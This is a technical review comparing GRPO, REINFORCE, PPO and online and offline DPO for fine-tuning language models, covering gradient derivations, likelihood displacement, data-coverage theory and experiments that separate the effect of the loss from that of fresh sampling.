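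The contrast does reduce noise, but RL researchers could already explain why. REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 policy gradient algorithm, multiplies each rollout's gradient by its reward, so with rewards of 0 and 1 it learns only from correct rollouts. Subtracting the pass rate p from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because g(y) averages zero over the policy's own samples. If correct and incorrect rollouts have gradients of similar size, the subtraction multiplies the average squared size of a rollout's contribution by 1 − p. This halves the noise at a pass rate of 0.5 and cuts it to a tenth at 0.9, but barely changes it at 0.01. An ordinary baseline is enough to get this reduction, and PPO has one too.

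### Where the two updates coincide

Now take a group of two rollouts, one correct and one incorrect. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and GRPO's update is

½ · [ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ].

Online DPO on the same two rollouts makes the update βσ(−m) · [ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ]. If the policy still equals the reference, the margin is 0 and σ(0) is ½, which gives

(β/2) · [ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ].

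The two updates have the same direction and differ in size by the factor β. Even this difference has little effect under Adam, the optimiser that Wu and colleagues use, because Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the two rollouts get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from the prompt and DPO has no pair to train on.

The match is exact only for the first update on a batch, since GRPO may clip after that. Published GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If the correct response has 100 tokens and the incorrect one has 400, each token of the correct response gets four times as much weight as each token of the incorrect one, while DPO weights all 500 tokens equally. With the token-level averaging described in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, GRPO's update for the pair has the same direction as DPO's. GRPO's KL term causes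 no difference at this point, because its coefficient β(π_ref/π − 1) is zero when the policy equals the reference.

With two rollouts, the match also holds for rewards other than 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.51 and 0.50. In this case, GRPO uses a reward model's scores just as DPO uses a preference label. With three or more rollouts, the sizes of the gaps matter. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, give advantages of about 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40.

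### How they part after the first step

DPO's weight on a pair, βσ(−m), falls from 0.5β to 0.12β as the margin m grows from 0 to 2. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the slope of σ(−m) is −σ(m)σ(−m), which is always negative, so the weight keeps shrinking as the margin grows. GRPO, by contrast, computes the advantages once for each batch and keeps them until clipping applies.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and both responses have 100 tokens. After several updates on this pair, each token of the correct response has gained 0.1 in log-probability, and each token of the incorrect one has lost 0.1. The totals have changed by 10 in opposite directions, so the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and DPO's weight has fallen to less than a quarter of its initial value. Under GRPO with ε = 0.2, the probability ratios are about 1.11 and 0.90, still inside the clipping range. Because the ratio multiplies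 the advantage, the push on the correct response is about 11% stronger than at the start, and the push on the incorrect one is about 10% weaker.

Sampling new pairs does not remove this difference. Online DPO measures the margin against the frozen reference, so it gives even a new pair a low weight if training has already moved the policy far toward the preferred response. This shrinking weight is how DPO's loss applies the KL penalty during training. GRPO without a KL term does not use the reference and gives the new pair full weight.

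A developer could remove the difference by copying the current policy into the reference before every update. The margin would then be zero each time, so online DPO and two-rollout GRPO would keep making the same updates. But nothing would hold the policy near its starting point, as in versions of GRPO that omit the KL term.

### What each method climbs on average

The calculations so far assume that a method has both a correct and an incorrect rollout for a prompt. How often sampling produces both depends on the prompt's pass rate and the number of rollouts, and this changes how much weight hard prompts get. For rewards of 0 and 1, Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the average update on a prompt is the gradient of its pass rate, ∇p, multiplied by a weight. If the weights are positive, each method performs gradient ascent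 on an increasing function of the pass rate, and the choice of advantages determines which function.

The pass rate p is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the average gradient of a correct rollout is ∇p/p. The average over all rollouts is zero, so the average gradient of an incorrect one must be −∇p/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

E[ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ] = ∇p / [ p(1 − p) ].

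Two-rollout GRPO samples one correct and one incorrect response with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Its update is then half the difference between the two responses' gradients. Multiplying that probability by the average update gives exactly ∇p, so two-rollout GRPO performs gradient ascent on the pass rate, as REINFORCE does.

In a very large group, p̂ is close to p, so the update is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference. On average, this equals ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p.

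Suppose a developer using DPO samples a large pool of rollouts and picks one correct and one incorrect response from it. The first update is β/2 times the difference, and that difference is the gradient of the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

The table gives the weight on ∇p at three pass rates, omitting DPO's constant. It also includes fine-tuning on correct rollouts alone, which Davis and Recht say performs gradient ascent on log p, and GRPO with 16 rollouts, calculated from their formula for finite groups.

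| Method | Function it climbs | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | No simple formula | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| GRPO, very large group | 2·arcsin√p | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on correct rollouts only | log p | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| DPO, first update, pair from a large pool | log[p/(1 − p)] | 4 | 11 | 101 |

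A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 25 times the weight of a prompt at 0.5 under DPO, five times under GRPO with a very large group, and the same weight under two-rollout GRPO. The figure for large groups is overstated, because a real group has to contain both a correct and an incorrect rollout before GRPO can learn from it. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 do, compared with 2% of groups of two. The weight for groups of 16 therefore levels off at √15, or about 3.9, as the pass rate approaches zero. The DPO figure has the same problem, since at a pass rate of 0.01 the pool would need about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of containing a correct one.

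The log-odds in the last row comes mainly from the search for a pair rather than from DPO's loss. If a developer samples only two rollouts per prompt and skips the prompt when both pass or both fail, the average first update of online DPO is β∇p, so it follows the gradient of the pass rate, as two-rollout GRPO does. GRPO can also be moved towards DPO's function, since Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance of the rewards instead of their standard deviation makes GRPO follow the gradient of something close to the log-odds.

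Davis and Recht doubt that any of these functions is best. With a single prompt, they all have the same optimum, because an increasing function of p is highest when p is highest. With many prompts, the optimum is still the same if the policy is flexible enough to put all its probability on correct answers for every prompt. A limited policy has to trade prompts off against each other, but Davis and Recht think the practical effect of the choice of function is hard to guess, and they see no reason to prefer any function to p itself. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between log loss and hinge loss in classification, where each does better on some tasks.

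This supports the view that the methods differ only in their settings, but a shared update direction is weak evidence for it. Fine-tuning on correct rollouts uses no incorrect responses, yet its average update on a prompt points in the same direction as DPO's and GRPO's. The average update of any method that makes correct answers more likely on average, and uses only the correctness of the policy's own rollouts, will match DPO's "up to a positive weight".

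### The experiment with two rollouts

Before Wu and colleagues, developers usually chose groups of about 16 because they thought GRPO needed a large group to estimate the mean and standard deviation well. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of two still provides an accurate baseline on average, though a noisy one for each pair. If the true pass rate is p, a correct rollout has an advantage of 1 when its partner is wrong and 0 when its partner is right, so its advantage is 1 − p on average. An incorrect rollout's advantage is −p on average. Both averages equal the reward minus the true pass rate.

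Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They also trained the two Qwen2.5-Math models separately on 7,500 questions from DAPO-Math-17k. They tested the models on MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, sampling 32 answers per problem.

Both versions of GRPO went through the training questions ten times, which took 1.2 million rollouts with groups of 16 and 150,000 with groups of two. Each batch had 512 rollouts, which came from 32 prompts with groups of 16 and 256 prompts with groups of two. The two-rollout version therefore made an eighth as many updates, and the researchers gave it eight times the learning rate to compensate.

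They report that two-rollout GRPO kept 98.1% of the average score of 16-rollout GRPO while using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH took 2.4 hours instead of 9.3.

The result is slightly weaker for mean accuracy, the share of the 32 answers that are correct. Averaged over the five training runs and five tests in the paper's main results, mean accuracy is 22.4% before training, 38.3% with two rollouts, and 39.4% with 16. The two-rollout version therefore kept 97.4% of the 16-rollout score and 94% of the improvement. The loss was mostly in the smaller models, with 1.5 billion parameters, which did worse with two rollouts in all 15 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The larger model did better with two rollouts in six of its ten comparisons, but was about 0.4 points worse on average. The share of problems solved at least once in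 32 attempts was almost the same overall, at 57.7% and 57.8%, but individual tests varied a lot. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 46.8% of the problems at least once with two rollouts and 56.4% with 16.

The revised paper also reports runs on geometry problems with images and on code generation. In a test on MATH, the researchers removed the factor √(p̂(1 − p̂)) from GRPO and compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Without this factor, as group size increases, the update shifts from gradient ascent on p towards gradient ascent on the log-odds, which is what DPO's first update does. Training followed a similar trend at all four group sizes, which fits Davis and Recht's suspicion that the choice of function matters little.

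Other experiments also found diminishing returns from larger groups, but not all of them suggest that the smallest group is enough. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, going from 5 to 8 rollouts raised the average score by 1.0%, while going from 8 to 16 added only 0.2%. *Search-E1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Reducing the group from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points, because groups of three often had no contrast between a success and a failure. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also attributes GRPO's gains from larger groups mainly to having fewer groups without a contrast. At a pass rate of 0.5, half of all groups of two have no contrast, compared with a quarter of groups of three and 6% of groups of five. Wu and colleagues put eight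 times as many prompts in each batch, which probably made up for many of the pairs without a contrast.

Gradient measurements support the view of GRPO as a single comparison. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems with groups of two, four and eight rollouts. The gradients had about two effective dimensions at every group size, so extra rollouts did not add new directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups because more rollouts gave a better estimate of the difference between correct and incorrect responses.

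Small groups can also do well outside language models. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) used GRPO in classical RL environments with groups of 8 to 128 episodes, and groups of 8 generally did best. More frequent updates explained only part of this advantage.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two-rollout GRPO might not reach the best possible performance, because when a policy is very good or very bad at a prompt, both rollouts in most pairs get the same reward and provide no training signal. They also argue that small groups do no harm on hard questions if the total number of rollouts is equal, but this argument concerns exploration, and their main experiment did not equalise the totals.

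### Is GRPO then a form of DPO?

The first version of *It Takes Two* links GRPO to DPO by proving that both are contrastive, but its definition of contrastive is so broad that the proof does little to show they are the same method. It calls a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of positive responses and lowers that of negative ones, with coefficients that can be arbitrary functions. Any policy gradient with a baseline meets this definition, because rollouts above the baseline count as positive and those below it as negative. This includes REINFORCE with a constant of 0.5 subtracted from its rewards, and PPO when each response has a single advantage. If one of the coefficients can be zero, even fine-tuning on correct responses qualifies.

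Lambert's definition is stricter, because it requires the loss to come from comparing examples with each other. GRPO still qualifies, since each rollout's advantage depends on the others in its group, while REINFORCE with a constant baseline does not. So GRPO shares a property with DPO that some RL algorithms lack, but that property comes from how GRPO estimates its baseline. PPO uses a value network instead, and few people would say that replacing the value network with a group average turns RL into something else.

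The experiment also leaves open whether the two methods make the same update, because it compares GRPO at two group sizes and does not include DPO. DPO's success with pairs motivated the use of two rollouts, but a simpler explanation within RL for the good result is that a noisy baseline is good enough when each batch covers many prompts. The two-rollout version also kept GRPO's fresh sampling, fixed advantages and clipping, none of which are part of DPO's loss. Testing whether the losses are interchangeable would require training one copy of the model with each loss on the same fresh rollouts.

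The mathematical case is strongest for online DPO and two-rollout GRPO. Their first updates are identical up to β, and a developer can keep them identical by refreshing the reference. For offline DPO, the updates match only on the first step. The formula for the average difference, ∇p/[p(1 − p)], holds only when the responses come from the policy whose gradient we are taking. After the first update, the stored responses come from an older policy, so the average DPO update is no longer guaranteed to point towards a higher pass rate for the current policy.

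## The argument that training on fresh samples is a different kind of learning

After the first update, a stored dataset no longer matches the policy's outputs. Some researchers think this makes RL a different kind of learning from offline contrastive training, even if the two share an optimum and start with the same update. RL optimizes the average reward of the responses the policy currently gives. An offline loss measures agreement with a fixed set of comparisons, and that agreement can improve while the policy's own responses get worse.

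### What each method averages over

For a prompt x, the gradient of a policy's average reward is

∇ E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] = E_{y∼π}[ ( r(x, y) − b ) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where y ∼ π means that the responses come from π, and b is the baseline. The policy has two roles in this formula. Training changes its parameters, and its probabilities determine which responses enter the average. Each update therefore changes the average that the next update has to estimate, which is why PPO and GRPO keep generating new rollouts. The offline DPO loss averages over pairs from a fixed distribution μ, from the first update to the last.

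A developer could estimate the RL gradient from stored responses by weighting each one by π(y | x)/μ(y | x), but the estimate becomes unreliable as π moves away from μ. PPO uses a similar weighting, token by token, when it reuses a batch. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more probable, the response gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such responses dominate the average. Weighting also can't account for responses that μ never produces, because they are not in the data.

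### Two policies with the same loss

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with three responses and a single comparison. Its reference policy gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does, but the problem also arises when the probability is small. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data contain only one comparison, in which A beats B. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and β = 1.

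| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.35 |
| First policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.79 | −0.81 |
| Second policy | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

Both trained policies make A nine times as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss, which depends only on that ratio. But the second policy produces A 89% of the time, while the first produces it only 9% of the time. The first policy is worse than the reference, although its loss is much lower than the reference's. It is also four times as far from the reference as the second policy, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

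One round of sampling reveals that the first policy favours C. A group of eight rollouts contains about seven Cs on average, so a judge that recognises C as bad will give most of the group low scores. In 43% of groups, all eight responses are C and the rewards contribute nothing to the GRPO update. In the others, the update moves probability from C to the better responses. Even without a judge, a KL penalty computed on these rollouts would lower the probability of C, because C is nine times as probable under this policy as under the reference.

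Whether DPO would reach the first policy depends on how the network generalises. If the policy had an independent score for each response, plain gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Once A was nine times as probable as B, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.09 and 0.06, so C would have become less probable.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) states as a theorem that DPO does not change the probability of a high-reward response that is missing from the data. This cannot be exactly right, since probabilities have to sum to 1, and here C's probability falls even though the loss does not act on it directly. But the loss does lack a term that would raise the probability of a good missing response. In a language model, responses also share parameters, so training on A and B can greatly raise or lower C's probability.

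### Why both responses can become less probable

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The loss can still fall, as long as the worse response's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

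Razin and colleagues found displacement with a single prompt and single-token responses, although earlier researchers had blamed it on limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. They fine-tuned three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to variants such as lowercase "yes". IPO had similar effects.

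The explanation starts from how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, and has another list W_z for each token z. The token's score is the inner product W_z · h. To favour y⁺ over y⁻, training moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻, which changes the score of every token, including those outside the pair.

Suppose h and the token lists each consist of a single number that represents negativity: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves h in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, away from negativity. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, lowering h by 2 changes them to about 0.25, 0.002 and 0.75. "No" is now 133 times as probable as "Never", up from 18 times, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real models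 have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the token lists, but training on pairs of similar responses can cause the same problem.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = s⁺ · s⁻ − s⁺ · s⁺

Here s⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and s⁻ is the same sum for the other response. Pairs with high CHES scores contributed most to displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

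Later papers add other causes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithm in the loss. Halving B's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 increases the margin as much as doubling A's from 0.45 to 0.90, so the worse response can dominate training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and barely changed that of an unrelated one. It suggests that updates also affect responses with similar meanings, so training on many pairs could lower a preferred response's probability. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), both responses eventually became less probable in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by replacing the regulariser in DPO's derivation,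 the KL divergence, with other measures of distance.

Displacement can also be useful. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) consider three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the others. If people prefer the second to the first, a linear reward implies that the third is better still. DPO trained on that pair should then lower the probability of both responses and raise that of the third. (The rewards printed in the paper make the third response the worst, but the conclusion holds if the two reward weights are swapped.) In a simulation with 100 responses and pairs from only the first 50, both DPO and online RL lowered the probability of the preferred responses on average and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data.

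Displacement is not unique to contrastive losses. GRPO's first update on one good and one bad rollout has the same direction as DPO's, so it can raise the probability of "Yes" in the same way. But if it does, "Yes" appears more often in later GRPO batches, where a judge can penalise it, whereas offline DPO keeps training on "No" and "Never". Sampling the pairs from the model before training does not solve this, and Razin and colleagues' analysis covers such pairs too.

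### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues turn the argument into a mathematical result about coverage, which is how well the training responses include those that a policy would produce. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference policy. Their global coverage condition is that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy that the network can express, every prompt and every response. This is a severe demand. Among the 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token responses in the earlier example, at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰ or less. If the network can express a policy that always gives this response, C_glo is at least 10²⁵⁰. Their local condition applies the same bound only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, and its constant, C_loc, is never larger than C_glo.

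Suppose that the learned reward, explicit or implicit, has an average squared error e on responses from the reference policy. With π* as the optimal policy, Song and colleagues prove that

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O( C_glo √e )

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O( C_loc √e ),

where O means at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The first bound needs global coverage, while the second needs only local coverage and a limit on the reward model's scores.

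They also prove that without global coverage, a policy can meet the accuracy requirement for DPO and still be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the reference produces only A and B, and β = 1. Take the optimal policy and multiply both probabilities by e^(−0.1). Each implicit reward is now wrong by 0.1, so e is only 0.01, but the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to C. The reference never produces C, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO. Neither result establishes whether gradient descent would find such a policy. An infinite divergence requires a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models avoid this, but the divergence can still be very large.

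The guarantee for RLHF depends on limiting the reward model's scores to between −R and R. The optimal policy for the reward model must do at least as well on the KL-penalised objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. The penalty can therefore be no larger than the gain in average score, which is at most 2R, so

KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this limit, RLHF can fail in the same way as DPO. If the reward model assigns C an unlimited score, RLHF always outputs C. They defend the assumption of a limit by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. Their result does not contradict Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem, because the theorem requires reward models and policies to match, and limiting only the reward model breaks that match.

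The limit can still be too loose to help much. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20, and a policy that far from the reference could always give a response that the reference produces once in 485 million samples. Song and colleagues note that errors can grow exponentially even when the divergence is bounded, so they doubt that covering the optimal policy alone would be enough for RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi attribute to them the stronger claim that it is enough and explain it by exploration, but the theorem is about a fixed reward model that gets no new labels.

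### A KL penalty without new labels

Estimating the KL term in the RLHF objective requires samples from the current policy, whereas DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference only on stored responses. Song and colleagues therefore propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. At each step, a developer computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the KL term. Nobody has to judge the new responses, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a value network.

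In the three-response example, the new term distinguishes the two policies, because the first has a divergence of 1.79 and the second 0.44. But it measures distance, not quality. Among all policies that make A nine times as probable as B, the divergence is smallest when C has a probability of 0.14, whatever C's reward. The KL term would still penalize the first policy even if C were the best response.

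Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarisation, using Pythia models of two sizes and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

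These results are good evidence that fresh samples help even without new judgements. However, HyPO's win rates on summarisation were below those published for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain all of online RL's advantage and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### The reward model also has to guess

One reply is that RL still relies on a guess about C, but the guess is in the reward model. The example compares only A and B, which does not constrain C's score. With β = 1, a reward model could give A −1.61, B −3.81 and C 2.20, and it would fit the comparison as well as any other model with the same gap between A and B. The optimal policy for these scores gives A 0.09, B 0.01 and C 0.90, the same as the first policy. Fresh samples would not reveal the mistake, because the reward model would give every C a high score.

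A limit on the scores helps only if β is large enough. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1 rules out this reward model at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the scores that lead to the first policy are only −0.16, −0.38 and 0.22, which are within the limit.

Xu and colleagues accept part of this reply. They trace the errors of both methods to narrow preference data, but argue that RL can correct some of them during training. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated responses outside the data, but PPO kept those responses improbable, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. They also claim to prove that PPO's possible solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. But their proof that DPO has extra solutions depends on a reference policy that gives C a probability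 of zero. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, the reward model above lets PPO reach the first policy too.

If the judge has learned only from the same stored pairs, the reply therefore refutes the claim that RL is safer just because it samples. It fails if the judge has other information about C, for example because the judge is a rule that checks answers or a person who labels new responses. It also does not refute HyPO's use of samples, since estimating the KL term requires no judge.

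Better offline losses may also reduce the need for fresh samples. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The amount of data it needs to compete with a policy π depends on how well the data cover that policy, as measured by

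C^π = E_{y∼π}[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

This is 8.1 for the first policy in the example and 1.8 for the second. By contrast, theory for simple policies suggests that both PPO and DPO need data that covers every candidate policy well. Huang and colleagues' guarantee shows that some of offline DPO's weakness comes from its regulariser rather than from the lack of new samples. The guarantee assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy, so it would not apply to a dataset that systematically left out C.

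### Online DPO samples too

The other reply is that contrastive training can also use fresh samples, as online DPO does. If it starts by sampling pairs from the first policy, 18% of them would contain exactly one C. If the judge prefers the other response in such a pair, DPO directly lowers C's probability relative to that response's. GRPO with two rollouts gets the same comparisons, so the ability to discover C does not depend on which of the two losses the developer uses.

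*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that online sampling can make DPO itself far more efficient. The proof uses a simplified policy whose response scores are linear functions of known features, and it assumes that labels follow the true Bradley–Terry preferences. Each round samples a new batch from the current policy, labels it and minimises the DPO loss. With a large enough batch, the first round moves the policy closer to the target. Without any special incentive to explore, the policy's next samples then cover the target better, which makes the following round's data more informative.

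Let C measure how poorly the policies near the target may cover it, R bound the distance between the starting and target parameters, and ε be the error that the developer will accept. Up to constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

offline: at least C/ε²

online: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

For example, with C = 10,000, R = 9.2 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 1,000,000 comparisons offline and about 45,000 online. Both methods still need about C comparisons before they can learn much, because the first batch comes from the same starting policy. The lower bound applies to any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy, regardless of which loss it uses. The online result requires correct labels on every batch, because a policy trained with a biased judge would learn the judge's preferences.

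The boundary between offline and online training is less sharp than it appears in this comparison. Kim and colleagues also describe a two-round DPO method in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen before training. The fixed half contains responses that distinguish well between possible reward functions. In their simplified setting, this removes the dependence on C, so good offline data can replace much of the repeated sampling.

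This second reply refutes the claim that fresh sampling separates GRPO from DPO, since a developer can add it to DPO without changing the loss, but it leaves open the narrower claim that online training differs from offline training. If a dataset never contains C and the judge can recognise C as bad, online training can correct a mistake that is absent from the stored comparisons. It is less clear how much of the gap observed in practice comes from this. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the separate preference model used to label new responses also accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

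## Experiments that separate the loss from the source of the data

Most comparisons between RL and contrastive training set PPO or GRPO against offline DPO, so they change both the loss and the source of the data. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out, PPO trains on fresh responses and DPO on stored ones, so if PPO wins, the reason could be its loss or its data. A third run, online DPO, can separate the two by applying DPO's loss to fresh responses. The gap between offline and online DPO then measures the effect of fresh data, and the gap between online DPO and PPO or GRPO measures the effect of the loss.

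### One model, several refresh intervals

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta made this comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). Every run in their main comparison started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the policy generated the training responses, and the researchers updated the copy to match the current policy every s steps. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when s = ∞, in which case all the responses come from the starting model. All the DPO runs, including the offline one, therefore learned from the model's own responses and differed in how old those responses were.

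The mathematics prompts came from NuminaMath, a large collection of problems with reference answers, and a program checked each final answer. Each DPO pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect response, picked at random from those sampled for the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests, averaged over 50 answers per problem.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
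|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

GRPO scores 4.4 points higher than offline DPO on MATH-500. The online DPO run separates the effect of the data from that of the loss. Fresh responses add 5.0 points, and switching from DPO's loss to GRPO's subtracts 0.6. On the NuminaMath test, fresh responses add 3.2 points and the switch subtracts 0.8. The standard errors on AMC 2023 are 4 to 7 points, too large to rank the methods.

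Updating the response generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, and it lets a developer generate all the responses for those 100 steps in parallel.

For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt formed the DPO pair. The tests were AlpacaEval 2.0, with its correction for length, and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. Two OpenAI models judged the responses on both benchmarks.

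| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

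(The paper's own table has two of these columns under the wrong headings. Its average gains for online over offline DPO, 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard, should be about 57.8% and 44.4%.)

Fresh data matters more here than in mathematics, since online DPO beats offline DPO by 12 to 30 points. The loss matters too, but neither loss is consistently better. Online DPO beats GRPO by 4 to 8 points in three columns and trails it by 4 in the last. The reported error estimates cover only variation in the evaluation, so we don't know how much these gaps would change in a second training run.

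### How different the two losses were

In the mathematics runs, offline DPO kept its reference policy frozen, while semi-online and online DPO updated theirs along with the generator. They did this because a frozen reference made length collapse more likely. Part of the 5-point gap could therefore arise because the semi-online and online versions were less constrained to stay close to the starting model. In the instruction-following runs, every version of DPO had a frozen reference and the gap was larger, so the reference is unlikely to be the main cause.

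The refreshed reference also makes the near-tie between online DPO and GRPO less surprising. With s = 1, the reference equals the policy at every update, and in that case online DPO and two-rollout GRPO make the same update up to a constant. The mathematics runs therefore compared two methods with very similar updates. The instruction-following runs kept DPO's shrinking weights, and the two methods' scores were further apart in those runs.

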